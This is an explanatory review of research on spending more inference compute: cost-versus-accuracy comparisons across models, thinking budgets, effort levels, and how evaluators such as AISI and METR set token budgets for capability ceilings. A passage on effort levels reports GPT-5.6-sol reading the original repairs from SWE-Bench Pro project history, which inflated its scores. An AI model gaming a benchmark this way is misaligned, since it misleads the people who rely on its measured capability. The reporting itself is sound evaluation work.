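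The budget unit B is the most a model may write for one direct answer, 131,072 tokens in mathematics and programming and 393,216 on agent tasks. A method with multiplier m has to satisfy

Σ<sub>t</sub> τ(c<sub>t</sub>) ≤ mB,

where τ(c<sub>t</sub>) is the number of reasoning and answer tokens in call t. In mathematics and programming, the methods are:

- a direct answer (m = 1)
- two answers and a simple selection rule (m = 2)
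- three answers and a judging call by the same model (m = 4)
- an answer, a critique and a revision (m = 4).

Yang and colleagues count the compute used by every call, including calls for judging and criticism. They ran the revision method only on Flash and Qwen3-Next, because the other models' context windows were too small.

The multipliers limit spending but don't equalise it. On 60 mathematics problems, Flash solved 52 with three answers and a judge, at $0.176 per problem, and 48 with revision, at $0.096 per problem. A buyer can still see from such figures what each option costs and how well it works.

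The table compares Opus with the most accurate cheaper configuration in each domain, taking the less expensive one in a tie.

| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one answer | Best cheaper-model configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.0%, $0.103 | Flash, three answers and a judge: 86.7%, $0.176 |
| Programming | 93.0%, $0.028 | Flash, one answer: 99.0%, $0.013 |
| App workflows | 92.5%, $0.097 | Flash, best of two plans: 51.2%, $0.020 |
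| Terminal tasks | 43.3%, $1.930 | Flash, one attempt: 10.0%, $0.307 |

Flash beat Opus in programming at less than half the price and without extra compute. In the other three domains, no cheaper model matched Opus, whichever method it used. Opus's lead in mathematics is only five problems, too few to be statistically significant, but its lead in workflows is very large.

Extra compute can improve a model a lot without making the model worth buying. GLM-5 solved 66% of the programming problems with one answer and 81% when it wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more example tests. Writing two programs and choosing between them cost $0.212 per problem. A direct answer from Flash cost about a sixteenth as much and was right far more often.

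A low token price doesn't guarantee a cheap answer either. GLM-5's output tokens cost less than a sixth as much as Opus's, but its direct answers in mathematics cost $0.175 per problem. Judging by list prices, GLM-5 used roughly 55,000 tokens per problem and Opus roughly 5,000. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* shows a similar trade-off on a test of reasoning over long texts, where models trained with about a tenth of the compute needed ten times as many tokens to reach the same score.

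Using off-peak prices changes one of the conclusions. DeepSeek charges about half as much outside peak hours, when most of the Flash calls ran, but the table uses peak prices. At half price, three answers and a judge cost $0.088 per mathematics problem, and a vote among the three answers, which got 50 right, cost $0.072. Both are then cheaper than Opus, though still less accurate, so they become reasonable choices for a buyer who can't spend 10 cents per problem.

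Six of Opus's seven programming failures used numpy, a common Python library that the grading system didn't have. With numpy installed, all six programs passed, and Opus's score rose from 93% to 99%. Before the fix, GPT-OSS with two programs per problem seemed to beat Opus, 97% to 93%. Afterwards, GPT-OSS was behind and cost nearly twice as much. Yang and colleagues kept 93% as the official score because Opus could have tested its programs in the same environment and didn't. That is reasonable for judging the whole set-up, but 99% is a better measure of how well Opus writes programs.

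Cost per completed task can also mislead a buyer. With one attempt per workflow, Flash cost about 4 cents per completed task and Opus about 10. This favours Flash only if the buyer can retry failed tasks and the retries succeed independently. If each workflow gets only one attempt, Opus costs 7.7 cents more per attempt and completes 148 workflows instead of 78, so it is the better choice if a completed workflow is worth more than about 18 cents. That threshold would be lower if failed attempts caused damage.

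### Why agents cannot simply try again

SELF-POT doesn't let agents reset a task or choose among several finished attempts, because a failed attempt can leave lasting changes, such as a deleted file. In the parallel methods, the model writes two or four plans, picks one and carries it out once. In the sequential method, the model reviews its progress after every two turns.

On average, the parallel methods completed 4 to 5 percentage points fewer workflows than a direct attempt. Much of this gap came from technical failures rather than bad plans. MiniMax failed to complete the planning stages on 159 of 160 workflows, and GPT-OSS failed on 117 with two plans. These failures also made the methods look cheap, at $0.001 per workflow for MiniMax. Flash completed 82 workflows with two plans and 81 with four, compared with 78 without planning, so planning may have helped slightly when it worked.

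Regular self-review did more harm. Flash completed 55 workflows with it, gaining 11 and losing 34. This difference was significant even after correction for multiple tests. The review also raised the cost from 2 to 3 cents.

An agent that only looks things up can repeat a run, but this takes a lot of compute because each attempt repeats the searches and rereads the results. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotpotQA, a vote among three runs raised accuracy from 38.3% to 44.4% and used three times as many tokens. On FEVER, which tests fact-checking, the same increase in tokens raised accuracy only from 62.2% to 63.3%. A version of Reflexion did best on both, but it stopped retrying when its answer matched the answer key.

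On GSM8K, revising a finished run once raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with 28% more tokens, and beat a vote that used more than twice as many. The revision may have recovered answers that the agent format had lost, since the starting score is suspiciously low. Mirzaei's 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.7% with one chain. This could explain why the gain seems to contradict the poor results for self-correction in other studies.

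### When the model itself reasons for longer

With reasoning models, a developer can also use more compute by asking for more thinking in a single call. Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues compared this with voting and self-correction in *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025). They tested three small open models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. The table totals the results from both contests at a budget of 24,000 thinking tokens.

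| Use of the budget | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 38 of 60 | 34 | 22 |
| Vote among three answers | 37 | 36 | 25 |
| Answer, feedback and revision | 38 | 35 | 19 |
| Three answers, combined by the model | 46 | 37 | 22 |

At this budget, voting (self-consistency) solved 98 problems across all three models, a single chain 94, and self-reflection 92. These results hardly support the conclusion by Iacobacci and colleagues that self-consistency and self-reflection can make better use of compute than a longer chain. Having the model combine three answers looks more promising, with 105 solved, but nearly all of its lead comes from Qwen3-8B.

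Small differences mean little on such short contests. Qwen3-8B even solved two fewer problems from the 2024 contest with 24,000 tokens than with 20,000. The budgets may also have been unequal, because budget forcing set a minimum number of thinking tokens but no maximum. Voting and combining used a temperature of 1, while the other methods used 0.

Yang and colleagues cite other evidence against very long chains. In studies by Ghosal and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues, a single chain beyond a certain length did worse than parallel samples with the same total number of tokens. Long agent runs can behave differently. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues compared one run of 10 million tokens with ten runs of 1 million. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with the single run, even though the ten runs counted as a success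 if any of them was right. The test had only twelve problems, and the runs used tools and could submit many answers, so they weren't single chains of thought.

Many commercial models have named effort levels instead of a token budget. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort in 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of them. The abstract reports that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues allowed 16,000 per call.

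Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at "high" effort and 73 at "xhigh", gaining five tasks and losing eight. This doesn't show that more effort harms the model, because each agent task ran only once per level, and in a separate test with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as chance would produce.

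Reasoning effort has a clearer effect on cost. On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at xhigh, partly because the agent made almost twice as many calls. Switching reasoning off can also be expensive. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4 on tasks it solved at every level, and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort.

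Some of the apparent gain from higher effort came from looking up the answers. In SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history can contain the original repair. GPT-5.6-sol looked at it in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

They recommend starting at the lowest effort and moving up only when a check shows that the attempt failed. They report that this always matches or beats using the highest effort alone. That is guaranteed if the calculation reuses the same runs, because every task that fails at the lower levels still gets its highest-effort run. In practice, the approach needs a reliable checker and, for agents, a way to undo the failed attempt.

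The benefit of more effort varies widely between models and tasks. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), going from low to high effort raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by 23.6 points, while GPT-5.4's scores at three levels were within 3.7 points of each other. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), more effort improved task completion for both models tested, and Claude Sonnet 5's cost per solved task was highest at low effort. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on a particle-physics analysis. Maximum effort cost $69 per session, twice as much as the default, and averaged 38%, compared with 36% for the default. The test couldn't detect even a large difference, because it had only three sessions per level and default scores ranged from 8% to 89%.

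### How evaluators look for a ceiling

Someone assessing a dangerous capability needs to know what a well-funded attacker could achieve. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gave models up to 50 million tokens per hacking task. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The average run still cost only about $10, but a full evaluation is expensive because it includes many tasks and repeated runs.

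McFadyen and colleagues extended this approach to other fields, using models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The table shows the average gain from raising the usual token budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
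| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an improvement of about 25% on those benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens.

These scores are closer to coverage than to the accuracy of a single submitted answer, because a model could submit up to 999 answers per run, and on most benchmarks a run succeeded if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model also learned whether each answer was correct. This is a fair way to measure hacking ability, because an attacker can see whether an attack worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, a user usually couldn't tell which answer was right, so the ceiling may be well above the accuracy a user would get.

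The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models on its hacking tasks, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

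To choose a budget, AISI and its partner Irregular suggest plotting cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed) against budget. It should fall at first, as more runs have time to finish, and rise later, when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. The lowest point is a good budget for someone paying for results, but some hard tasks may be solvable only with a larger budget, where the average success costs more.

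To estimate the most a model can do, it makes more sense to raise the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets" on this principle, and treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising with budget when the test ends. It now tests frontier models at several budgets and reports which tasks they can solve and how reliably.

METR has also begun to compare agents with people at equal cost. Its expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person with the same budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models could spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up a highly optimised program. Their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The human baseline is very uncertain because it rests on an estimate that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% of speedup.
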